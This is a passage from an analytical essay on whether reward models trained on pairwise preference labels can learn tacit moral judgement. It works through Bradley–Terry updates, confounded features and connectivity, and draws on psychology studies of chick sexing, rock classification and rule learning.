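The brothers' boldest claim is that principles "can never capture the know-how" that an expert gets from dealing with many concrete cases. Their evidence comes from the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who studied how people respond to a standard dilemma. A man called Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his wife, and the interviewer asks whether he should steal it. On Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, then in use, the most mature answer ranks the right to life above the right to property. Instead of ranking rights, a girl called Amy thought about the wife's continuing need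 for her husband and looked for a way to deal with the druggist that would keep everyone on speaking terms.

Gilligan then attributed Amy's judgement to a principle, roughly that someone who has what would keep another person alive should give it to them. The brothers object that Amy was not relying on any such principle. Intuitive people like her tended to offer banalities when interviewers pressed them for principles, such as wanting to make the world a better place. Someone who learned only from those statements would miss nearly everything good about their answers.

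This suggests an argument for learning from choices. Suppose a rater prefers reply B to the baby-shower prompt because it lets the colleague stay away, but gives the reason as "more polite". A learner that relied on that reason might start producing stiff, formal notes. The rater's choices would be a better guide. Over hundreds of prompts, the rater would choose curt replies that let people decline over courteous ones that pressure them, even without ever managing to explain why. A choice depends on everything the rater responded to, while a stated reason contains only what the rater can put into words, and perhaps something made up afterwards.

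Some evidence suggests that people often reach a judgement before they form the reasons they give for it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, cite studies of scientific reviewers who reach an overall judgement and then use the official criteria to justify it, and of judges who describe deciding on a hunch and reasoning afterwards. They also cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Adding rules did not reduce the disagreement, but having inspectors review one another's work did. This weakens the case for written standards, but it doesn't support verdicts without reasons either, since inspectors who review each other's work presumably discuss it.

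The argument from choices has two weaknesses. First, choices also reflect irrelevant things that influenced the rater, and even a clumsy reason can expose a bad motive. Second, Amy's case proves less than the brothers want. She stated principles poorly but talked very well about Heinz, his wife and the druggist. Her example shows that a general principle can leave out what a good judge sees, but not that a description of the particular case would also leave it out.

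### Written criteria against the verdicts themselves

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much written criteria miss about people's preferences. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had already made for their own purposes. Editors had put stories on a homepage, reviewers had accepted papers, programmers had merged code and Reddit users had upvoted jokes. The researchers used this data to build 42 tasks in seven fields. In each task, a model has to predict which texts people favoured.

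They compared three kinds of predictor. The most limited relied on programs that check something definite, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. A criteria model added written standards such as "no stumbles read aloud", which a language model applied to each text. An automated search found these criteria by looking for what separated favoured texts from the rest. A full model was a language model trained on the texts and verdicts, with the criteria scores added where they helped.

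Both models learned from the verdicts. The criteria model used them to set the weight of each criterion, but all its information about a text came through a list of written standards. The experiment therefore did not compare a pupil who hears reasons with one who hears none.

The researchers scored each predictor by how often it ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen unfavoured one. Guessing scores 0.5. They treated whatever the full model achieved above 0.5 as the predictable part of people's preferences, and calculated how much of it the criteria recovered:

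share captured by criteria = (criteria model's score − 0.5) ÷ (full model's score − 0.5)

On average, the criteria captured about 61% of predictable preference in peer review and in fiction, about 85% in humour, and 86% to 89% in software, mathematics, press releases and public comments on regulations. Results varied a lot between tasks. On individual tasks the criteria missed up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in software, two fields where people tend to assume quality can be checked. The result for humour surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Standards like misdirection worked well for jokes, though programs could check very little of what makes a joke funny.

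Story upvotes show how the calculation works. The texts were short stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts, and a story counted as favoured if its score reached ten. The criteria model scored 0.607 with eight criteria and 0.665 with 144. The researchers estimated, from how often the search was still finding new criteria, that further searching would raise the model's score to 0.668 at most. The full model scored 0.792. Measured above 0.5, the criteria therefore captured 0.165 of the full model's 0.292, or 57%.

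For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model ranked highest a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with top marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model ranked highest a first-person account with no dialogue and the opposite marks. The models also often picked different winners from groups of real stories written to the same prompt. When only one of the two picks had done well with readers, it was the full model's 101 times and the criteria model's 69 times.

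#### Removing the wrong cues

A model trained on whole texts can pick up cues that have nothing to do with quality. Many low-scoring "stories" were moderators' notices that a post had been removed, and a model could have scored well just by recognising them. The researchers deleted these notices. They also balanced the lengths of the stories, because popular ones had been 30% longer on average.

They then looked for less obvious cues. One test scrambled the words of each text. If a criterion meant to measure pacing still separated popular texts from unpopular ones, it was really measuring vocabulary or length. Another test compared only texts that were alike in some suspect respect, such as their date, to see whether a feature still predicted anything. In a third, a language model judged whether the feature concerned the quality of the work or the circumstances in which someone posted or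 collected it. To correct for a cue, the researchers compared only texts that matched on it, cut the words that carried it, or subtracted its statistical effect from the predictions. To check their tests, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of the others, and the tests detected it.

The fiction result weakened but held up. Subtracting the effects of 70 such cues lowered the full model's score from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria. But timing alone, including a story's place in the order of posting, predicted upvotes at 0.829, better than the full model did from the stories themselves. When the researchers added timing to the other controls, the full model's lead fell from 0.097 to 0.037. Some of what looked like unwritten taste may therefore have been an effect of posting early.

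The full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the thirteen tasks that went through the full subtraction. The researchers call the other ten uninformative because subtraction also removes real merit that correlates with a cue. For example, a longer story may be better partly because it is longer. That is a fair point, but the evidence for a gap in those ten tasks then depends on weaker controls.

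#### More judges, and more weight on criteria

The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in a judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. In academic work, criteria captured 64% of what is predictable about paper prizes, 61% for acceptances and 58% for citations. Spangher and colleagues connect this pattern with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares and that change too often to write down. Tact seems a good candidate, since what counts as prying differs between offices and between decades. But the correlation is weak support, because the researchers acknowledge that the number of judges mostly tracks whether the task involved a popular vote, a single decision or a prize, so something else about popular votes could explain it.

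They also tested what happens when someone selects texts by written criteria. For each of several hundred prompts, they gathered a pool of machine-written candidates and some real ones, and had both models rank the pool. On average, the text the full model ranked highest was at the 71st percentile of the criteria model's ranking, and the text the criteria model ranked highest was at the 69th percentile of the full model's. The researchers conclude that choosing by criteria loses more of the unwritten part than choosing by the full model loses of the written part. A defender of preference labels would predict a difference in this direction, but it was only two percentile points and disappeared for answers to mathematics questions. Nobody had rated the machine-written texts, and the researchers left an actual training run for later.

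#### What was missing from the criteria

In a follow-up, a language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how popular it was, and the researchers trained a model on the descriptions and verdicts instead of the stories. With all the training data, the model trained on descriptions kept 77% of the advantage that a model trained on the stories had over the criteria. In a smaller trial, the researchers rewrote the descriptions as flat plot summaries with no evaluative language, and this made almost no difference.

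So most of what the general criteria missed in the stories could be put into words, as long as the words were about the particular story. This fits Amy's answers and the teacher's redescription of the colleague in the baby-shower lesson. But the descriptions didn't say which stories were good. The model had to learn that from the verdicts, which is what a defender of labels says verdicts can teach. The describer may also have used unstated judgement in choosing which 60 words to write.

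None of the 42 tasks is moral, and a story's popularity is a poor stand-in for whether a reply treats a grieving person well, so the study supports the moral case at best by analogy. Its verdicts are votes, acceptances and prizes, not preference labels. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, so a good editor's rubric might have closed some of the gap. Spangher and colleagues claim only that several other explanations fail to account for the gap, not that they have shown it to be tacit knowledge.

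They also only partly support the case for continuing to collect preference labels. They think that people who know they are being studied tend to report the preferences they can articulate, which would remove what makes their choices valuable. They recommend learning from judgements people make in ordinary life, and from apprenticeship and correction by a social group, rather than returning to pairwise comparisons by raters.

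### Reliable without understanding

If a learner did become a good judge from verdicts alone, philosophers who ask for reasons could reply that it would resemble the people who sort day-old chicks by sex at a glance, the standard example of being right without being able to say why. Nobody objects to this in chick sexing, but Annas and other intellectualists want more from a moral judge, because a person who can't explain a judgement may be reliable without understanding anything.

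A triage nurse might have an excellent record of spotting which patients are in serious pain without being able to say how she does it. If she is partly going by how much people grimace, she will miss serious pain in stoical patients, and neither she nor her colleagues will know why. Her record could stay excellent for years if few stoical patients came in. If she could say that she watches patients' faces, a colleague could object to that method.

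De Cruz offers evidence that expert perception needs scrutiny. Critics praised the colours of a supposed Vermeer as magnificent, but found them insipid once Han van Meegeren showed that he had forged it. In one study, researchers put a matchbook-sized outline of a gorilla into a set of lung scans, and 83% of expert radiologists missed it while searching for nodules, although most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Training had taught them what to notice and, it seems, what to overlook. De Cruz observes that experts often check their impressions with other methods or other experts, which people don't do when they recognise a coin.

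She also holds that such skills require teaching as well as practice, because teaching helps learners focus on what matters, and people who merely imitate tend to copy useless steps along with useful ones. This is a good objection to learning by imitation, but less clearly one to learning from verdicts, since a learner who finds out that a version without the useless step was just as good has a reason to drop it.

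Someone can reject rulebooks and still think that a good judge can say something about her judgments. *Knowing more than we can tell* treats virtue as a kind of know-how that nobody can codify, but criticises both Annas's account and an opposing one. A nurse doesn't need a theory of pain to say that a patient stopped talking when she pressed his side.

The Dreyfus brothers give discussion a larger role than their slogans suggest. They say a wise expert will doubt even a judgement that seems obvious. He reviews how he came to see the situation that way and deliberately attends to things he first thought unimportant. If that doesn't change his mind, he talks to people who disagree. Each person tells the story that led him to his view and tries to see the case as the other does. They may never agree, but the brothers think each should be able to appreciate the other's decision. When two raters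 disagree about the baby-shower invitation, the dataset gets one label for A and one for B, and neither rater hears the other's story.

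## How much a comparison leaves open

A set of sound verdicts can be consistent with wrong ways of seeing a case. How many depends on what a reward model does with one comparison and on what many comparisons leave undecided.

### From a choice to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater picking B over A depends only on the gap between their scores:

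P(B beats A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

The probability that one answer is preferred to another is modeled as the logistic function of the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

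Training lowers a loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the rater made:

loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model scores baby-shower reply A at 0.2 and reply B at 0.5, and the rater picks B. The gap is 0.3, so the model gave B a probability of 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. The size of the correction depends on the error term, 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. If the gap had been 3, the error term would have been about 0.05, and the label would have changed the model very little.

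To see what the correction changes, take a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer. Each weight then moves as follows:

change in weight = learning rate × error term × (amount of the feature in B − amount in A)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and some invented feature counts, the label for B has these effects:

| Feature | Reply A | Reply B | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
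| Lets the colleague stay away without explaining | 0 | 1 | +0.043 |
| Asks for an answer by Thursday | 1 | 0 | −0.043 |
| Length, in hundreds of words | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.017 |
| Exclamation marks | 3 | 0 | −0.128 |
| Gives the date | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap between the replies grows from 0.3 to about 0.77, and about four-fifths of that growth comes from the exclamation marks. Their share is this large only because A has three of them, and the gap would grow less if the model recorded only whether a reply had any. But training changes the weight of every feature that differs between the replies, whether or not the rater cared about it, because the label doesn't indicate which feature mattered.

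A real reward model is a language model whose last layer computes a weighted sum like this one, over thousands of internal features that training also changes. The error term works the same way.

Other pairs can correct the mistake. If exclamation marks appear in winning replies about as often as in losing ones, the updates to their weight roughly cancel, while the updates to the weight for the way out keep adding up. The number of pairs this takes then matters.

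### Counting the bits

A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possible explanations. If one of 1,000 candidate features determines the rater's preference, and each feature appears in one of the two answers at random, independently of the others, then an error-free label eliminates the candidates in the losing answer, about half of those remaining. Since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024, about ten labels can be enough to identify the right feature. A wrong candidate may survive that many by chance, but after 17 labels the probability that any wrong candidate remains is under 1%.

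Mistakes make the search slower. If raters are right 75% of the time, each label carries at most

1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.189 bits

Picking one feature out of 1,000 takes just under 10 bits, so the learner needs at least 53 labels. A crude learner that counts how often each feature agrees with the raters would need more, but about 170 labels are enough to give it a 99% chance of picking the right feature.

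A teacher can do the same in one sentence by saying, "What matters is whether she can stay away without explaining herself." This works only if the learner, unlike Gomes's novice, knows what those words refer to. Learning from labels has a similar requirement, because training cannot give weight to a feature that the learner neither detects already nor comes to detect during training.

Fifty or even 170 labels is very few for a developer, but those figures rest on the generous assumption that a single feature decides the comparison. If any combination of the 1,000 features might matter, the learner needs at least 1,000 error-free labels, or about 5,300 at 75% accuracy. Features that matter only in some situations raise the number further. A large company can still afford that many labels.

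A comparison can also be more informative than a mark on a single answer. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives the example of a learner trying to locate the centre of a bell curve from random samples. The reward is positive everywhere, so a judge marks every sample as good and the marks add nothing. If the judge instead picks the better of two samples, the choice shows which is nearer the centre, and the learner can narrow down the centre's location quickly. Similarly, a supervisor who calls every draft "fine" teaches less than one who picks the better of two without comment.

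### When more labels don't help

All these counts assumed that the features vary independently. Suppose instead that in every pair the preferred reply allows for the colleague's possible loss, is longer and has a gentler tone. These features are confounded, meaning they always occur together, so we cannot tell from the verdicts which of them matters. If the three differ by the same amount in every pair, their weights will have grown equally even after a million pairs, and a model that relied on length alone would have fitted the labels just as well.

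More pairs of the same kind would not resolve this ambiguity. They would make the model more confident without separating the three features.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a well-known example from the video game CoinRun. Programs trained on levels where the coin is always on the right can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. Those programs learned from rewards, so the problem isn't limited to comparisons.

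Testing a reward model on fresh pairs from the same source doesn't reveal whether it has confused length with consideration, because length predicts those verdicts too. On three benchmark tasks, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that rewards learned from large amounts of preference data had high test accuracy, but programs trained to maximise them behaved poorly. The same could happen in RLHF when the assistant starts writing its own answers, because the longer ones may no longer be more considerate. A reward model that relies on a surface cue, as real ones sometimes do, may then reward a long, gentle note that pesters the colleague to come.

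Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain why nobody can separate the effects of perfectly correlated features, and measure what happens when the correlation is imperfect. They used answers rated separately for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated the labels by a rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight. The reward models saw only the texts and the labels. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the models got 67.8% of new pairs right if the correlation still held, but 59.7% if it was negative. That correlation is realistic, since it is 0.63 across the whole dataset. But it doesn't explain the whole drop, because the accuracy of models trained on uncorrelated qualities also fell, from 69.3% to 64.5%.

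More data would eventually have helped in that experiment, because some of the training pairs did separate the two qualities. An imperfect correlation makes such pairs rare, but a larger dataset would contain more of them. If the correlation were perfect, no amount of similar data could resolve the ambiguity.

Confounding can also come from the raters. In Anthropic's early data, the helpfulness and harmlessness raters wrote different kinds of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on a version of this data, with each rater's aim as an input, and tested them on the opposite combinations, such as a helpfulness rater judging replies to a provocation. When each aim had always appeared with the same type of prompt in training, all three designs they tried scored just under 55%, barely better than guessing. Including more of the opposite combinations in training helped, as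 did a design that discouraged the model from encoding the type of prompt. The researchers still think design changes can help only to a limited extent, and recommend deliberately varying the features when collecting comparisons.

Pukdee and colleagues measure the problem with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two scoring rules a model might learn, they divide the rules' disagreement on the training pairs by their disagreement on the test answers. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two rules. If "longer is better" and "a way out is better" agree on every training pair but disagree on the test answers, connectivity is zero. The researchers' upper bound on the model's error grows as connectivity shrinks, so at zero they can guarantee nothing about the error.

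The researchers also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general requests from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Models trained on the two safety datasets, which had the lowest connectivity to the test, were 74% and 75% accurate. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, reached 78%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs produced the best result, 82%, despite lower connectivity than SHP, which the researchers attribute to wider gaps between the scores. Connectivity therefore explains only part of the differences in accuracy, but the results suggest that labels on one kind of case can leave a lot undetermined about another.

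### Pairs that separate

One extra pair of replies to the same prompt would separate the features in the baby-shower case. Reply C is short and brisk: "Shower on Saturday at three, my place. Come if you like, no need to reply." Reply D is long and gentle. In it, the sender tells the colleague how much everyone has missed her and how much it would mean to have her there, and asks her to explain by Thursday if she can't come. A rater who cares about leaving her a way out will pick C.

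Length and gentle tone both favour D, so if a single feature decides the preference and the label is correct, the choice of C rules out both. If raters are right 75% of the time, one choice of C triples the odds that the way out is the deciding feature, compared with either length or gentle tone. Four such choices in a row would multiply those odds by 81.

But the model may have learned only that invitations should always let people off, and nothing about the leave. Other replies to the same prompt won't easily fix this. Both replies share the prompt, so anything it adds equally to their scores cancels out when the formula takes the difference. A feature of the prompt can affect training only if it changes how much some feature of the reply is worth. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think this happens often, and give the example of conciseness, which is worth more in a summary than in a story.

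To teach the model to use the remark about the colleague, the developer therefore has to vary the prompt. Suppose the user writes that the colleague "has been asking about the party since she came back from leave in the spring". The original reply A is now better than B, because B's reassurance that she need not come would seem odd. The replies are the same, but changing a few words of the prompt has reversed the label. No fixed preference for gentle notes or for offering a way out can fit both labels, so the model has to use those words. Varying the prompt in this way achieves much of what a teacher achieves by pointing at a line on the page.

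So well-chosen pairs can teach without words, as Vigani's ski instructor did by offering a choice between two ways of standing. But whoever wrote C and D already had to know that length and tone were plausible mistakes. A developer who had never thought about exclamation marks wouldn't write a pair to rule them out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think it implausible that anyone could list all the relevant features.

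Pukdee and colleagues caution that the Bradley–Terry formula is appropriate when the winning and losing answers to a prompt are produced independently. When someone makes one answer by editing the other, which is the natural way to write a separating pair, the formula may not fit the raters' true preference probabilities. Training then finds the closest fit the formula allows. That fit may still rank the two answers correctly, so such pairs remain usable, but their scores need to be interpreted with care.

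### Why low bandwidth is no barrier in principle

Wang, Liu and Jin proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) that, for a wide range of preference models, learning from comparisons is little or no harder than learning from the numerical rewards used in ordinary reinforcement learning. This is a good answer to the worry about information. Comparisons seem less informative than rewards because anyone who has the rewards can work out the comparisons.

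Their method puts an interface between the raters and the learning program. The interface keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons so far. When the program needs a reward for an attempt and these functions roughly agree on it, the interface returns a number without consulting the raters. Otherwise, raters repeatedly compare the attempt with a fixed reference attempt, and the interface inverts a formula such as Bradley and Terry's to turn the win rate into a number. For example, an attempt that wins 57.4% of the time scores 0.3 more than the reference. The program needs no more attempts than it would with real rewards, and the raters' workload depends on how complicated the reward functions are, not on how long the program trains.

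The proof assumes that the true reward is among the functions considered, that the formula linking score gaps to choices is known, and that a larger gap always noticeably raises the win rate. A rater who never errs breaks the last assumption by picking the better answer every time, however small the gap. Wang and colleagues show that the best policy can then be impossible to determine. For example, if a program can either give a middling answer every time or gamble between an excellent one and a terrible one, knowing the order of the three answers doesn't settle which option is better. Raters' inconsistency therefore helps measure gaps, although it slowed the search for a single feature.

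Very large gaps cause a similar difficulty. A gap of 6 gives the better answer a 99.8% chance of winning and a gap of 8 gives it 99.97%, so telling them apart could take thousands of comparisons. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, earlier methods that collect labels during training needed exponentially more comparisons to guarantee a good result as the range of rewards grew. Chen and colleagues removed the exponential growth partly by comparing new answers with those of a steadily improving model, which keeps the comparisons close. The practical gain was modest. A simplified version won 73.3% of comparisons on new prompts, against 72.4% for a standard method.

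For the moral case, these results rebut the complaint that a comparison contains too little information to learn from. They don't show that comparisons can replace explanations, because a numerical reward also comes without a reason. The guarantee in Wang and colleagues' proof also covers only the setting in which the program learns. If longer replies are always more considerate in that setting, a program that favors long replies can satisfy the guarantee and still fail elsewhere.

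### What "slightly better" adds

Some raters, like those who used Anthropic's eight-point scale, also grade how much better an answer is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest making such grades numerical by telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. In the worked update, the target for B would then be 0.75 instead of 1, and the error term would shrink from 0.426 to 0.176. If the rater called the replies equally good, the target would be 0.5 and the error term −0.074, which would bring the scores closer together. In each case the update acts on the same features in the same proportions, and only its size or direction changes.

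Liu and colleagues found that finer grades helped a small Llama model on an unfamiliar test set, where it reached 76.7% accuracy with plain choices, 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. On familiar material the differences were under half a percentage point. The grades came from a strong reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can grade this consistently. Developers often discard such information. Meta's Llama team collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and dropped the other comparisons. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to a plain choice before training.

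The strength of a preference matters most when one improvement comes at the expense of another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error and another that polishes the style of two other answers. Counting wins ranks the second model higher. They prove that no method using only better-or-worse labels can always find the best available model. Their proof is consistent with the work of Wang and colleagues, who recover the strength of a preference from how often raters choose each answer. But Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real choices reveal this strength, because raters would reject an obvious spelling mistake about as reliably as dangerous medical advice.

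Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The payments were hypothetical, and money is an awkward measure of what one owes a grieving colleague. Still, a high figure could show that sparing her matters more than a better joke about cake, and a plain choice can't show that. But if a rater would pay $20 to have reply B instead of reply A, the developer still doesn't know whether the money is for the way out, the gentle tone or the extra forty words.

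## Experiments on verdicts, pointing and explanation in human learners

Psychologists have taught people to classify chicks, rocks, scans and striped discs, sometimes telling them only whether they were right and sometimes also showing them where to look. These tasks are not moral, but they let a researcher add or remove one part of a teacher's correction and measure the difference, which is hard to do with a child's upbringing.

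### A minute of instruction on chicks

Chick sexers, who are famous for being unable to explain their judgements, also seem to learn from verdicts alone. Egg producers want to remove the males before spending money on feed, but a rooster's comb appears only about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, people in Japan found that they could sex chicks on the first day by a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent. A professional squeezes the vent open and looks for about half a second. The best professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get over 98% of them right.

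In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey quotes one sexer's remark about a difficult bird: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professional chick sexers with an average of 24 years' experience. All had learned by sorting live birds, which experts then checked. They estimated that they had needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best. None remembered seeing a diagram. The feedback was close to a bare verdict, and one hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs.

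So far this fits the Dreyfus brothers' picture of expertise very well. Biederman had studied a published set of 18 pictures of the bump, on and off, for almost two decades without seeing any difference between the males and the females. The researchers asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of the pictures that mattered. But once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females.

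They turned this into a sheet of instructions that took about a minute to read. Readers had to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between their ends or just above them. A male's swelling looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or like an upside-down pine tree.

Thirty-six students and staff with no experience of chicks sorted the 18 pictures. Some then read the sheet, and everyone sorted the pictures again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among those who read the sheet and fell from 59.0% to 54.1% among those who didn't, so a second look alone didn't help. Before the instruction, how hard novices found each picture correlated only weakly (.21) with how hard professionals found it. Afterwards the correlation was .82, higher than the .57 between one half of the professionals and the other.

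The five professionals scored only 72% on these pictures, but the test differed from their work. Most of the pictures showed rare types, and a sexer with a live bird can press on the bump to bring out its shape. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type is, the expected scores were 84.1% for the professionals and 89.8% for the instructed novices, both well below what professionals achieve at work. The novices also hadn't learned to handle a chick, so a minute of reading had not made them better sexers than the professionals.

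A more serious limitation for the dispute about verdicts is that nobody told either group of novices which of their answers were right. The experiment therefore compares a minute of teaching with no teaching, and doesn't show how quickly verdicts would have produced the same improvement. But it does show that much of the skill could be put into words. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but the trade seems to have trained people for decades without writing this down.

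Horsey explains why people need training to sex chicks. Children learn to tell dogs from cats without lessons, but people kept poultry for thousands of years without learning to see the sex of a chick, though they had good reason to want to know it. He thinks unconscious mechanisms pick up which features go with which category, but only among features we are already attending to. He cites experiments in which people learned a regularity without being aware of it, but only when they were attending to the relevant items. Our attention goes to the right features of dogs and faces without help, but something has to direct it to the right features of chicks. After enough repetition the judgement becomes fast and automatic, and the sexer feels that she "just sees" the answer.

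On this account, people learn chick sexing from pointing as well as verdicts. The professionals all said they looked at the bump, and an apprentice who knew this had already received the most valuable pointing. Verdicts then taught her to interpret what she saw. Similarly, the Duke baseball players knew before the drill began that they should watch the pitch.

Horsey allows that long, careful observation can direct attention without anyone else pointing, as it presumably did for the Japanese pioneers. A run of bad verdicts could do the same by giving a learner a reason to look elsewhere. Biederman and Shiffrar's novices tended to judge birds with a large bump to be male. That guess beats chance, but it fails for males with small bumps and females with large ones. Someone who had to pay 35 cents for each of these mistakes would probably start to doubt it.

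### Rocks, captions and highlighting

The instruction sheet for chicks combined a location with a description and some sketches, so we can't tell which of these helped. In *Feature highlighting enhances learning of a complex natural-science category*, Miyatsu, Gouravajhala and colleagues (2019) tested descriptions with and without pointing. They trained people on 12 types of rock and then tested them on rocks they hadn't seen. In the first experiment, some learners saw each picture with the rock's name, while others also saw a caption describing the type's key features. The caption made no difference. In the second, the researchers attached the same descriptions to the relevant parts of the picture, and these learners did better on new rocks. In the third, the advantage was still there two days later.

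The words were the same in each case, and the benefit came from connecting them to something the learner could see. If a caption mentions a glassy surface, the reader still has to find the glassiness in the picture, and a beginner may not know what counts as glassy. Gomes's novice, who reads that a piece of music is elegant, has the same trouble. But the learners who got the highlighting always got the words too, so the experiments don't show that pointing would have worked without them.

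Meagher, McDaniel and Nosofsky (2022), in *Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning*, found that highlighting features did not always help people classify new rocks, so the benefit was less general than it first seemed. Highlighting helped reliably when the types were easy to confuse, such as anthracite and obsidian, and the highlighted features were good guides for telling them apart.

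Meagher and colleagues also gave some learners causal explanations of why the rocks had the highlighted features, but these added no benefit beyond the highlighting. This result may not apply to moral teaching, because an explanation of how a rock got its crystals is not much like a moral reason. Someone who knows which crystals to look for can name the rock without knowing how they formed. The teacher's reason in the baby-shower case tells the trainee which part of the invitation counts and what is wrong with it, and without that reason the trainee might not know what to look for.

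Explanations of the correct answer have done better. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* describes earlier work by Corral, Carpenter and others in which people learned complex concepts better, and applied them better to new cases, when the verdict came with an explanation of the correct answer. In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, people with no medical training learned to spot cancers in mammograms. Those who could review each image with the suspicious area outlined and a note on the diagnosis needed about 40% fewer blocks of training than those who got only feedback. But only four people took part in that version, and the outline alone may explain the improvement.

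People are also poor judges of whether verbal explanations have helped them learn. Do and Thomas (2023), in *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*, used six pairs of easily confused rocks. In three pairs, people can tell the two types apart, at least partly, by a feature they can describe. In the other three, they have to combine several qualities, and no short description is enough. Written descriptions improved accuracy only for the first three pairs, yet learners who received them expected to do better on the test even where the descriptions didn't help. So a trainee's feeling that her supervisor's reasons helped her understand is weak evidence that they did.

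The order of the pictures did help with both kinds of rock. People learned more when the types were mixed than when they saw all the examples of one type before the next. According to a common explanation that Do and Thomas describe, mixing puts different rocks side by side and so draws attention to their differences. The learners didn't notice this benefit. Whoever arranged the pictures was directing their attention without pointing at anything, as Vigani's ski instructor did.

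### Rules that people can and cannot state

The distinction between Do and Thomas's two groups of rocks comes from laboratory work with much simpler pictures. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, used discs filled with stripes that varied in thickness and tilt. For some participants, a disc belonged to category A if its stripes were thick and tilted, and otherwise to category B, which is an easy rule to state. For the others, a disc belonged to A if its stripes were "more thick than tilted".

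A computer can apply the second rule by putting thickness and tilt on a common scale and comparing two numbers. A person has to take in both at once and develop a feel for the combination, because she can't apply the rule by judging thickness first and then tilt. Psychologists call the first kind of category rule-based and the second kind information-integration. This report uses "statable" and "unstatable" instead, because what matters here is whether a learner can use a statement of the rule.

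The 58 students each sorted 600 discs and found out after every one whether they were right. About half of those in each version also heard the rule beforehand and got a reminder of it after each mistake. Over the last 50 discs, their average accuracy was as follows:

| Category | Verdicts only | Verdicts and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Statable ("thick and tilted") | 65% | 82% |
| Unstatable ("more thick than tilted") | 80% | 80% |

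Knowing the rule made a large difference, but only where people could use it. Rosedahl and colleagues had predicted this from a theory called COVIS, which holds that people learn categories in two ways. In one, they test rules that they could put into words. In the other, they gradually link a thing's appearance with a response, and being told the rule doesn't help.

The left-hand column shows that students given only verdicts did better on the category that nobody could usefully explain than on the one that a short sentence could explain. Only 3 of the 13 students who had to discover "thick and tilted" for themselves were using a rule of that form by the end, compared with 13 of the 14 who had heard it. The researchers think that people start with rules about a single feature and seldom try two at once. Many moral lessons have two parts, such as "Let her decline without a reason if she has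 been away and has been quiet since". A person learning this from verdicts might spend a long time trying single-feature rules such as "be gentle" and "keep it short".

The instruction "more thick than tilted" is hard to follow because nobody knows how to compare a thickness with an angle. The researchers acknowledge that it feels like comparing apples and oranges, and say the difficulty is deliberate. They note that a robot able to measure both could follow the instruction perfectly, so the instruction itself isn't necessarily bad. Whether a rule is articulable therefore depends on who is listening. A colleague with years of experience in bereavement care might know exactly what to do with "warmer, but less eager", while a new volunteer would have no idea.

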